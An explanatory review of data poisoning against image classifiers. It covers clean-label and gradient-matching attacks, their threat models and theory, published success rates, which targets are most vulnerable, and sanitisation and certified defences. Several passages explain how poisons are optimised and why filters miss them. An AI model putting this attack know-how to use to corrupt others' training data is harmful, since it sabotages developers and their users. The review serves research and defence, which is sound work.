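# Defences against data poisoning, and whether clean-label and gradient-matching attacks call for new theory

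## What are clean-label and gradient-matching attacks?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training data, or adds to it, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the idea to a 2006 attack on software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms and a 2008 attack on spam filters. Concern has grown as developers have collected more training data from the web than anyone can inspect. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a demonstration that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains that the collection still pointed to. That share is about 40,000 images.

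In a clean-label attack, every altered example still carries the label a human would give it. For example, a picture of a frog, changed too slightly for most people to notice, is still labelled "frog". *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient matching, a way of choosing these changes so that training on the altered pictures pushes the model towards one particular error.

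### Training, and what a poisoner can want from it

An image classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a labelled example, and the gradient of that loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises as each parameter changes. Gradient descent averages the gradient over a batch of examples, moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Every training example therefore has some influence on the final parameters, and anyone who controls an example can use it to influence them.

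Much of the research on poisoning uses CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 small training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as frogs and airplanes. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a standard benchmark based on CIFAR-10, in which training passes over the images 200 times in batches of 128, for a total of about 78,000 steps. If an attacker has altered 1% of the training images, or 500, the average batch contains between one and two altered images.

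Attackers can have three different goals. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers the model's overall accuracy, so developers can usually spot it in their ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning causes an error on one chosen test input, such as misclassifying one photograph of an airplane as a frog, while other predictions stay normal. Theorists call this instance-targeted poisoning, as in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021). A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to identify anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol. A backdoor attacker has to alter both the training data and, later, the input.

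Evasion is a separate kind of attack that alters an input at test time without touching the training data. It requires access to the input, which the attacker may not have. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but can send email to people inside the organisation that runs the filter, and some of that email may become training data.

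The simplest targeted attack would add the airplane photograph itself to the training set with the label "frog". A human reviewer would catch that, and in many settings the attacker can't choose the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures determine its label. Clean-label attacks don't require the attacker to control the labels.

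People are poor at spotting clean-label poisons. In a test reported by Han and colleagues, 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that changed an image but not its label. Some attacks called "clean-label" don't fit the description, though, because their changes are obvious. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced some early methods with the original settings and got badly distorted pictures, including an unrecognisable cat.

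### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and can change. Poisoning results mean little without one, because attacks that work under one set of assumptions often fail under another.

The poison budget is the number or fraction of training examples the attacker may change or add. A common choice is 1%, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10. These usually all come from one class, often the one the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a 1% budget can alter a tenth of one class. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the budget at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed a good deal with no consistent trend, so a percentage can mislead unless the dataset's size is given with it. Definitions also differ on whether poisons replace clean images or are added to them. The attacker replaces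 images in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) but adds them in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024).

The perturbation bound is the largest change allowed to a single example. For images, it is usually a limit per pixel. Colour values in a CIFAR-10 image range from 0 to 255, and the benchmark lets the attacker change each one by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Other experiments allow 16 or more. The bound is a rough stand-in for the requirement that a human would still give the image the same label, since it measures only the size of the change at any one point and not whether the change is visible.

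A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Xu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker in order to measure the strongest threat a defender could face. Geiping and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker knows the architecture but not the random starting parameters or the order in which training will use the images. The defender usually knows much less about the attack than the attacker knows about the model. In Han and colleagues' setting, the defender sees only the mixed dataset and does not know the number of poisons, the target, the class the attacker has chosen for it, the perturbation bound or the type of attack.

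The last parameter is how the developer trains. Training from scratch starts from random weights, with the poisons present throughout. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained, usually on other data, and adapts it to a new task. In its simplest form, often called transfer learning, the developer trains only the last layer and freezes the rest. The benchmark's fine-tuning test is correspondingly small, with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) point out in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* that fine-tuning is much easier to poison, because an attacker who has the frozen layers can work out in advance how the model will represent each poison. They also expect fine-tuning to become the most common way of using deep learning, because few people can afford to train a large model from scratch.

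A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the target the label the attacker chose. If the model classifies an airplane as a truck when the attacker chose a different label, the attack has failed. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The attack barely changes clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary test data, because one wrong answer among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images changes it by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

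### The attacker's problem

The attacker's aim is easy to write down. Let $F(x,\theta)$ be the model with parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, $x_t$ the target image, $y_{\text{adv}}$ the label the attacker wants for it, and $\Delta_i$ the change to training image $x_i$, whose label $y_i$ stays as it is. In the formulation that Geiping and colleagues use, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta^*(\Delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\Delta)\ \text{minimises the average of}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)\ \text{over all}\ N\ \text{training images}.$$

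The right-hand side is the developer's ordinary training on the altered data. The left-hand side is the choice of alterations, which the attacker has to make by anticipating the outcome of that training. In the CIFAR-10 case, $N$ is 50,000, $\Delta_i$ is zero for all but 500 images, and no entry of $\Delta_i$ may exceed 8 in either direction. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the attacker sets about 1.5 million numbers to change how the model classifies one image.

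For simple models, such as support vector machines and logistic regression, researchers have solved this two-level problem directly. Nobody can do this for deep networks, because the target's loss depends on the alterations only through $\theta^*$, the result of training. To find out how one pixel of one frog affects the classification of the airplane, the attacker would have to trace that pixel's influence back through all 78,000 training steps. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping et al., 2020) describes an earlier attempt to do roughly this, which worked on simple models but failed on deep ones, leading the researchers to conclude that neural networks might just be harder to poison. $\theta^*$ also differs each time a network is trained, because the starting parameters and the order of images are random, and the attacker sees neither in advance. Huang and colleagues found that poisons fitted closely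 to a single network failed to work on freshly initialised ones.

Every practical attack on a deep network is therefore an approximate solution to the problem above. A defence that stops a published attack has stopped only one such solution, and a better one may exist.

### Two shortcuts

Feature collision, the idea behind *Poison Frogs*, exploits how a classifier represents images internally. The next-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws boundaries between classes in the space of those features. The attacker perturbs frog pictures so that they still look like frogs but have nearly the same features as the target airplane. When the developer retrains the last layer, the boundary shifts to put the poisoned frogs on the frog side, and the airplane ends up there too. With the other layers frozen, Shafahi and colleagues needed only one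 poisoned image, and the attack worked in all 1,099 of their trials on a task of telling dogs from fish. They note that this task was unusually easy to poison because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801). The method also depends on the exact target file. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that mirroring the target image cut the success rate from 92% in their baseline to 7%. The features must also stay fixed during retraining. When Shafahi and colleagues let every layer train, the early layers changed so that the poisoned frog's features moved back among those of the other frogs, and the boundary barely shifted. With 500 poisons and training from scratch, feature collision succeeded in 1.33% of the benchmark's trials.

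Gradient matching drops the internal representation and works on the training steps. Suppose the attacker could slip in the airplane labelled "frog". Each time training used it, its gradient would push the parameters towards calling the airplane a frog. The clean-label rule forbids this, so the attacker perturbs $P$ correctly labelled frogs until their average gradient does much the same job:

$$\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta),y_{\text{adv}}\big)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big).$$

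The left side is the push from the mislabelled airplane, and the right side is the average push from the poisoned frogs, with $P$ equal to 500 in the CIFAR-10 case. The size of gradients varies enormously during training, so Geiping and colleagues ask only that the two sides point in a similar direction. They measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. If the match holds during training, a developer who lowers the loss on the poisoned frogs also lowers the attacker's loss, without ever seeing the airplane. The definition does not require the poisoned frogs to have features like the airplane's, so De Gaspari and colleagues note that defences which look for poisons out of place in feature space cannot be relied on to find them. Gradient matching was designed for training from scratch, which defeats feature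 collision, and it did far better in that setting in the 2020 tests.

### Defences, and three terms they rely on

Published defences fall into four families. Sanitisation removes suspicious training examples. For example, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, discard any image whose label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. Robust training changes the training procedure so that a few bad examples have less effect. Purification keeps every example but processes it to remove hidden perturbations. Certified methods provide a certificate, which is a proven lower bound on how much the training data must change before a given prediction can change. The families overlap. Hong and colleagues, for instance, purify the training images with an off-the-shelf image-generating model and derive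 a certificate from the procedure.

Differential privacy began as a way to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. A training procedure that includes deliberate randomness is differentially private if changing one example in the dataset can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. Practical versions usually allow a small extra margin. Because such a procedure can reveal little about any one example, it can also learn little from it, which is why it is of interest as a defence against poisoning. But the factor compounds as more examples change. If one changed example can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 1.01, 500 changed examples can multiply it by up to about 145.

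An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are combined, often by majority vote. Several certified methods train each model on a different part of the data, so a poisoned image can affect only some of the models.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points for which the class can produce every possible labelling. For example, classifiers that split a plane with a straight line can produce every labelling of three points that are not in a row, but they cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. A more flexible class can fit more patterns, but it generally needs more examples before its fit can be trusted. Learning theorists also use the VC dimension to bound the harm a poisoner can do. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a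 lower bound on the learner's error that rises with both the VC dimension and the fraction of poisoned examples.

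## Why does gradient matching work, and when does it fail?

Gradient matching works as long as the training steps that lower the loss on the poisoned frog images also lower the attacker's loss. It fails when the gradients of those two losses stop pointing the same way during training, or when the clean examples outweigh the poisons.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the attacker's loss is low when the model classifies the target airplane as a frog. The gradient of that loss is (3, 4), and the average gradient of the poisoned frogs is (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5 and their inner product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A training step on the poisons with learning rate 0.01 subtracts 0.04 from the first parameter and 0.03 from the second. To a first approximation, this lowers the attacker's loss by 3×0.04 + 4×0.03 = 0.24, almost as much as the 0.25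 from training on the airplane itself, mislabelled as a frog.

Clean examples dilute this effect and often oppose it. At a budget of 1%, the poisons contribute only (0.04, 0.03) to the average gradient. If the clean examples' gradients cancelled out, the same step would lower the attacker's loss by only 0.0024. They usually don't cancel, because the clean examples include thousands of correctly labelled airplanes, and a model that gets better at recognising airplanes becomes less likely to call the target a frog. If the clean examples contribute (−0.06, −0.02), the total gradient is (−0.02, 0.01) and the step raises the attacker's loss by 0.0002. For the attack to work, the poisons have to outweigh the clean examples on balance over training.

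### What Geiping and colleagues proved

Geiping and colleagues adapted a classical theorem about descent methods to explain why ordinary training can serve the attacker. Their Proposition 1 concerns a developer who trains by plain gradient descent, $\theta^{k+1}=\theta^k-\alpha_k\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^k)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss on the whole poisoned dataset and $\alpha_k$ is the step size. They assume that the attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ cannot fall below some fixed value, and that its gradient changes by at most $S$ times the distance the parameters move. Write $a_k$ for the gradient of the attacker's loss at step $k$, $g_k$ for the gradient of the training loss, and $\gamma_k$ for the angle between them. One step of training then raises the attacker's loss by no more than the following amount, which is negative when the attacker gains:

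$$-\,\alpha_k\,\|a_k\|\,\|g_k\|\cos\gamma_k\;+\;\alpha_k^2\,S\,\|g_k\|^2 .$$

The term with the cosine is the attacker's gain from alignment, which was 0.24 in the two-parameter example. The last term allows for the gradient changing during the step. The gain is larger than this allowance when

$$\alpha_k S\;<\;\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|a_k\|}{\|g_k\|}.$$

This form follows the proof, since the paper's statement of the proposition inverts the ratio of lengths. Whenever the condition holds, the step lowers the attacker's loss. In the two-parameter example with no clean data, the lengths are equal and the condition becomes 0.01 × $S$ < 0.96, which holds when $S$ is below 96.

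The proposition also implies that the gradient of the attacker's loss tends to zero as training continues, provided that the condition holds with a fixed margin at every step and the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number. The developer then unwittingly trains the model to a stationary point of the attacker's loss, where small changes to the parameters have no first-order effect on that loss.

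That conclusion needs a further assumption. The proof replaces the actual step size with the largest one the condition allows, and real steps can be far smaller. Suppose there is a single parameter $\theta$, with a training loss of $\theta^2/2$ and an attacker's loss of $(\theta+1)^2/2$, and training starts at $\theta=1$ with a step size of 0.5. The two gradients point the same way at every step, and the condition always holds. But $\theta$ halves each time, so training converges to $\theta=0$, where the attacker's loss is still 0.5 and its gradient is 1. Even reaching a stationary point of the attacker's loss would not guarantee success, since the gradient can vanish where the loss is still high. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the attacker can be sure of the chosen label only once the loss is below about 0.69, meaning the label's probability is above one half.

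Geiping and colleagues identify persistent alignment as their strongest assumption. The attacker maximises alignment at one set of parameters, usually those of a model already trained on clean data. The developer's model starts from random parameters and passes through tens of thousands of others that the attacker never sees. An attacker who could change the poisons without limit could guarantee persistent alignment by making them copies of the airplane labelled "frog", because their gradient would then match at every set of parameters. A bound of 8 or 16 colour levels rules this out, and the proposition includes no estimate of how much alignment remains.

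### What happens to alignment during training

Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment by training a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, once on clean data and once on poisoned data. They recorded the cosine similarity between the attacker's gradient and each batch's gradient, averaged over each pass through the data. Early in training the similarity was positive for both models. It stayed positive for the poisoned model but turned negative for the clean one, which means ordinary training was making the attacker's intended error less likely. They consider the sign more important than the size, because many batches contain one poison or none. The measurement supports their explanation, but the proposition requires alignment at every step after some point, and a positive average over a whole pass doesn't establish that.

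Alignment also varies widely between poisons. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tested different combinations of 500 gradient-matching poisons to find the smallest group that could make the attack succeed without the rest. For training from scratch, this was about 8%, or 40 images. For transfer learning, where the poisons have to match only the last layer's gradient, it was around 90%. Yang and colleagues explain that a full network's gradient has so many dimensions that a small perturbation can bring only a few images close to the target's gradient. As training went on, the gradients of these few effective poisons moved towards the target's gradient and away from those of their own class, which a defender might look for.

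Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly dealt with other attacks or simpler models. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) comes closest. It calculates how much the gradient aligns with the poisoning direction, but for a regression model and an attacker who flips labels. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies backdoors planted with a single training example. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows that, in a family of simple models, a model's reliance on a backdoor trigger can rise and then fall as the trigger used in training gets stronger. None of the three papers determines whether alignment persists when a deep network trains from scratch on clean-label poisons.

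### Success rates without a defence

Published success rates for gradient matching range from about a quarter of attempts to nearly all, depending on the test. The table gives the main results from 2020, all for models trained from scratch with no defence. TinyImageNet has 100,000 small images in 200 classes, and ImageNet has over a million larger ones in 1,000 classes.

| Test | Poison budget | Perturbation bound | Trials | Attack success rate |
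|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Geiping and colleagues) | 1% | 16 | 10 targets, 8 trainings each | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, average of three architectures (Schwarzschild and colleagues) | 1% | 8 | 100 | 26% |
| TinyImageNet benchmark, VGG16 (Schwarzschild and colleagues) | 0.25% | 8 | 25 | 32% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 (Geiping and colleagues) | 0.05% | 8 | 10 targets, 1 training each | 80% |

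The first two rows differ in more than the perturbation bound. The benchmark trains models for 200 passes over the data, compared with 40 in Geiping and colleagues' own tests. It also has the attacker prepare the poisons on a ResNet-18, then tests them on that architecture and two others. When Geiping and colleagues ran the benchmark, their attack succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, 36% on the fairly similar MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11, an older design. Preparing the poisons on all three architectures raised the VGG11 figure to 35%, so keeping the architecture secret gives only limited protection.

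The ImageNet result is less surprising next to the benchmark than its tiny budget suggests. The budget of 0.05% is roughly 640 images, more than the 500 allowed on CIFAR-10, and the 80% success rate means eight targets out of ten. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model whose design the customer can't see. They tried one target, with a larger bound of 32. In five trainings, the attacker's label came first once and was among the top five guesses every time.

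Gradient matching was not the strongest attack in every test. On TinyImageNet, Schwarzschild and colleagues had more success with bullseye polytope, a relative of feature collision that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. It succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%, a difference of only three trials out of 25. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, bullseye polytope's success rate was 2.33%. Researchers have continued to test new defences against gradient matching, including the one Han and colleagues published in 2026.

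Most developers randomly crop, shift and flip their training images. This practice, known as data augmentation, weakens the attack, especially when the attacker has not planned for it. Augmentation changes the poisons' gradients, so they match the gradient the attacker was aiming for less closely. In one CIFAR-10 test, Geiping and colleagues succeeded every time when the developer did not use augmentation. When the developer did, they succeeded 32.5% of the time if the attack had not been designed for augmentation and 91.25% of the time if it had.

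Spreading the poisons over several targets also weakens them. With a 1% budget, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 36.25% for four. Discarding data at random weakened the attack much less. Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of a poisoned ImageNet, and the attack still succeeded in all five runs. When they removed 70%, it succeeded in three of five. Random removal leaves the poisons' share of both the data and the average gradient about the same.

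### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. Xu, Lu and colleagues (first released as *Not All Samples Are Equal*, 2025; revised September 2026) ran gradient matching on the first 100 airplane photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. They tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels for each photograph, which made 900 attacks, and trained eight models per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trainings and 17.44% succeeded in three or fewer.

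They then looked for ways to predict these differences without running an attack. Their first measure was ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). To calculate it, a developer trains several models on clean data from different random starts and checks after each pass through the data whether the model classifies the target correctly. EPA is the share of these checks that are correct. If ten models train for 40 passes each and classify an image correctly at 380 of the 400 checks, the image's EPA is 0.95. Xu and colleagues hypothesised that images with high EPA are harder to poison.

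To test it, Xu and colleagues took the 50 highest-EPA and 50 lowest-EPA images in each of the ten classes and trained 72,000 models. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. Part of such a gap could be an artefact, because a clean model often misclassifies low-EPA images and may give them the attacker's label without any poisoning. For this reason, they excluded 1,135 of 9,000 image-label pairs when they compared labels within each class.

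A smaller experiment avoids the problem. It compared two groups of airplane photographs that clean models classified correctly by the end of training, with average confidence above 99%. Attempts to have the images classified as birds succeeded 46.8% of the time in the group with an average EPA of 0.996, and 90.5% of the time in the group with an average EPA of 0.925. The model's record over the course of training therefore showed which group was more vulnerable, even though its final confidence was similarly high for both. This fits the account of alignment above, in which the attack depends on the whole path of training.

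A bigger poisoning budget does not make up for a hard target. In a test with ten high-EPA images, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%. With ten low-EPA images, the attack still succeeded 70% of the time at a budget of 0.1%.

EPA separates extreme cases much better than it ranks ordinary images. Among 200 airplane photographs chosen at random, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, where, for one pair of classes, the attack succeeded on 65.6% of attempts against high-EPA images and only 25% against low-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned too little from 500 images per class for its record during training to mean much.

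### How much poison an attack needs

EPA does not account for which wrong label the attacker wants, so Xu and colleagues added two measures that do. One is the poisoning distance, the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model assign the attacker's label to the target. The other is an estimate of the necessary poison budget, taken from *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). In that paper, Lu, Kamath and Yu studied which parameters an attacker can make training converge to by adding examples.

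Training can settle at a given set of parameters only if the average gradient there is zero. The poisons' gradients must therefore cancel those of the clean examples. For logistic regression with two classes, Lu and colleagues showed that each poison has a limited capacity to do this. Let $w$ be the parameters the attacker wants. The inner product of $w$ with the gradient of any one example, however extreme, is never below about −0.28. If the clean examples' average gradient has an inner product of 0.028 with $w$, the attacker needs at least one poison for every ten clean examples. With fewer, no choice of poisons will work. For $c$ classes, the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples must be at least

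$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle W,\,G\rangle}{\mathcal{W}\big((c-1)/e\big)},\,0\right\},$$

where $W$ holds the weights of the model's last layer, $G$ is the average gradient of the clean examples with respect to those weights, and $e$ is about 2.718. The function $\mathcal{W}$ is Lambert's function, which returns the number $t$ for which $t e^t$ equals its input. The denominator is about 0.28 for two classes and 1.10 for ten.

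Lu and colleagues proved that, for linear models with two classes, the threshold is necessary and sufficient when the attacker can use any poisons. For neural networks, they proved only that it is necessary. A clean-label rule or a perturbation bound can only make the attacker's task harder, so the threshold remains necessary under those restrictions too.

The theorem, however, concerns a single fixed set of parameters, so it does not give a minimum budget for misclassifying one airplane. Many different sets would misclassify the airplane, and some may be much easier to reach. Xu and colleagues apply the formula to one convenient set, the one reached by the gradient step that defines the poisoning distance. It is therefore only a hypothesis that the result predicts the success of a targeted attack. The same is true of EPA and the poisoning distance, and the support for all three is correlational.

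That support is moderate. For each of the ten classes, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest wrong label to produce with the hardest. The poisoning distance and $\tau$ were each smaller for the easier label in eight classes, with horses an exception for both. Exceeding $\tau$ did not guarantee success. For the airplanes' hardest label, $\tau$ averaged about 0.24%, well under the 1% budget, but the attack still failed 43% of the time.

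Lu and colleagues also point out that gradient matching aligns only the direction of gradients, so retraining may not reach the parameters the attacker intended. When they adapted it to indiscriminate poisoning and added poisons equal to 3% of the clean CIFAR-10 data, the model's accuracy fell by 6 percentage points. An attack they designed to reach specific parameters lowered accuracy by almost 14 points.

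### What a defender can use

Gradient matching depends on the attacker anticipating how training will proceed, so a defender can try to make training harder to predict or remove the poisoned examples. Making training harder to predict may not be enough, because augmentation cut the attack's success rate by two-thirds but did little once the attacker knew about it.

A defender can also concentrate on the most vulnerable inputs. Xu and colleagues suggest prioritising low-EPA images for manual inspection, checks for agreement between several models, or certified defences. The scores take little compute compared with running attacks. On one graphics card, the poisoning distances for all nine wrong labels of a CIFAR-10 image take 1.3 seconds to compute, and the nine values of $\tau$ take about 30 seconds. A variant of EPA doesn't need the image's true label, because it records how often the model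 outputs its most common prediction. However, its correlation with attack success on the 200 random airplanes was even weaker, at −0.095.

These scores are useful only for inputs the defender has in advance, such as the faces enrolled in an access system. The defender also needs a model trained on clean data to compute them reliably. A developer who suspects poisoning may not have one, and a model trained on the suspect data could give a misleading score for the targeted image.

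## Can poisoned examples be found and removed?

Filters can find almost all the poisons in some attacks on fine-tuning, but the standard ones miss most gradient-matching poisons when a model trains from scratch. Sanitisation filters give each training example a suspicion score, usually calculated from its features, and remove the examples with the highest scores. Because attackers rarely poison more than 1% of the data, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can remove more clean examples than poisons. If a filter caught all 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 but also flagged 2% of the clean images, about two-thirds of the images it removed would be harmless.

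Each method also needs an assumption about how poisons differ from clean examples. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

### Distance from the class centre

The simplest filters assume that a poison lies unusually far from the average of the class whose label it carries. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed two such filters for tasks with two classes. If $\mu_y$ is the average of class $y$ and $\mu_{-y}$ the average of the other class, the filters keep an example $(x,y)$ only when

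$$\|x-\mu_y\|\le r_y \qquad\text{or}\qquad |\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle|\le s_y$$

respectively, where $r_y$ and $s_y$ are thresholds. The first filter limits the distance from the centre in every direction, and the second limits it only along the line that joins the two centres. The experiments applied both limits together.

Steinhardt and colleagues then bounded the harm that any attacker could do. The attacker adds $\epsilon n$ examples to $n$ clean ones, with any content and any labels, provided they fall in the region $\mathcal{F}$ that the filter accepts. A loss is never negative, so the trained model's total loss on the clean examples can't exceed its total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. Training minimises the second quantity, so no other model can have a lower one. It follows that the trained model's average loss on the clean examples is at most

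$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\ \text{average clean loss of }\theta\ +\ \epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big].$$

Suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.03, and no example that passes the filter has a loss above 0.2 under that model. An attacker who adds 30% poisoned data can then raise the loss to at most 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09.

The bound requires the loss on the training data to be close to the loss on new data, and the filter to keep the clean examples that matter. The loss must also be convex, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, which is true for support vector machines but not for deep networks. This form of the bound also treats $\mathcal{F}$ as fixed, as if the defender knew the true class centres.

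With the true centres, the filters protected two image tasks well, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and telling dogs from fish. None of the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the test error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. A set of IMDB reviews was much more vulnerable, because its 89,527 distinct words gave the attacker many irrelevant features to exploit. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

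Real defenders have to estimate the centres from the suspect data, and poisoned examples can pull those estimates towards themselves. When 30% of the data was poisoned, this raised the error on the digits to 40%. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image tasks when up to 5% was poisoned.

This result concerns indiscriminate poisoning, and a low average error does not protect a single targeted test image. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later showed that attackers who plan for such filters can evade them.

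Peri and colleagues tested a filter that removes the 1% of images in each class, about 50, whose deep features lie farthest from the class centre. It found only 395 of 800 feature-collision poisons. Each attack used 50 poisons, so roughly half of the images the filter removed from the poisoned class were clean.

### Nearest neighbours in feature space

Peri and colleagues' Deep k-NN method assumes that poisons have features close to those of the target's class but carry a different label. Suppose an attacker perturbs 50 frogs until their features fall among those of airplanes. Each poisoned frog then has at most 49 other poisoned frogs nearby. If the filter checks the labels of more than 100 neighbours, most will be airplanes, and the filter will discard the frog because its label differs from the majority.

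The number of neighbours, $k$, should therefore be more than twice the number of poisons. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the size of a class. Much larger values remove too much clean data.

In their tests, the filter found 799 of the 800 feature-collision poisons and removed 0.6% of the clean images. It also found all 510 poisons from the convex polytope attack, the forerunner of bullseye polytope, but removed 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded after filtering.

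These tests favoured the filter in two ways. The developer was fine-tuning a network already trained on clean data, so the features were trustworthy. Both attacks also work by moving poisons close to the target in feature space, and Peri and colleagues warn that the filter may be less effective against attacks that do not.

The vote also fails when poisons outnumber the genuine images around them. De Gaspari and colleagues let the attacker poison up to 70 images in a 500-image fine-tuning set (14%), while each class had only 50. Among attacks that had succeeded without a defence, 66% of the bullseye polytope attacks and 48% of the gradient-matching attacks still succeeded against Deep k-NN.

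### Directions of unusual variation

Tran, Li and Madry introduced spectral signatures in 2018 as a method for detecting backdoors. It assumes that poisons shift the features of a class in a shared direction. For each class, the defender finds the direction along which the features vary most and removes the images that lie farthest out along it.

This approach can miss poisons if clean images vary more in some other direction. Suppose the features of clean frogs have a variance of 4 along direction A and 0.25 along direction B. The attacker poisons 1% of the frogs and shifts them by 5 units along B. This shift is ten times the standard deviation of clean frogs along B, but it raises the total variance there only to about 0.5. Direction A still has the most variation, so the filter uses that direction and misses the poisons.

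SPECTRE, a 2021 method, corrects for this by rescaling the features so that clean data vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variance becomes 1 along A and about 2 along B, which exposes the poisons. The rescaling requires an estimate of the clean data's covariance, the table of the features' variances and the correlations between them. Rescaling with an ordinary estimate from the poisoned data would set both variances to 1 and hide the attack again. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, which limit the influence of a small group of outliers, and relies on them to recover the clean covariance well enough.

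These methods vary widely in how well they work, even against the backdoors they were designed for. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that carried the trigger. For one clean-label backdoor with 5% of the data poisoned, accuracy was 42% without a defence, 51% with SPECTRE and 86% with spectral signatures. For a backdoor that also changed labels, with 1.5% of the data poisoned, accuracy was 20% without a defence, 20% with SPECTRE and 31% with spectral signatures.

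Gradient matching is harder for these methods to detect, because its poisons must affect training in similar ways but may share no visible pattern. In De Gaspari and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, it succeeded 66% of the time against spectral signatures. The filter also removed so much useful data that clean accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

### The puzzling results against gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues examined the features of a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 4% of the images poisoned by gradient matching. In feature space, the poisons' distances from their class centre and from the target looked like those of clean images. They concluded that filters could do little better than random guessing at finding the poisons.

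Hong and colleagues later tested Deep k-NN against the attack on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons. The filter removed 31 poisons and 464 clean images, leaving 469 poisons in place. Removing 495 images at random would have caught about five poisons, so the filter did better than chance, but Hong and colleagues concluded that it fails to remove most poisons.

Hong and colleagues' own table, however, shows that the attack succeeded in only 3% of trials after filtering, compared with 65% without a defence. Their proposed defence reduced the rate to 9% at a similar clean accuracy. The filter seems to have worked by the measure that matters most to a defender, the attack's success rate.

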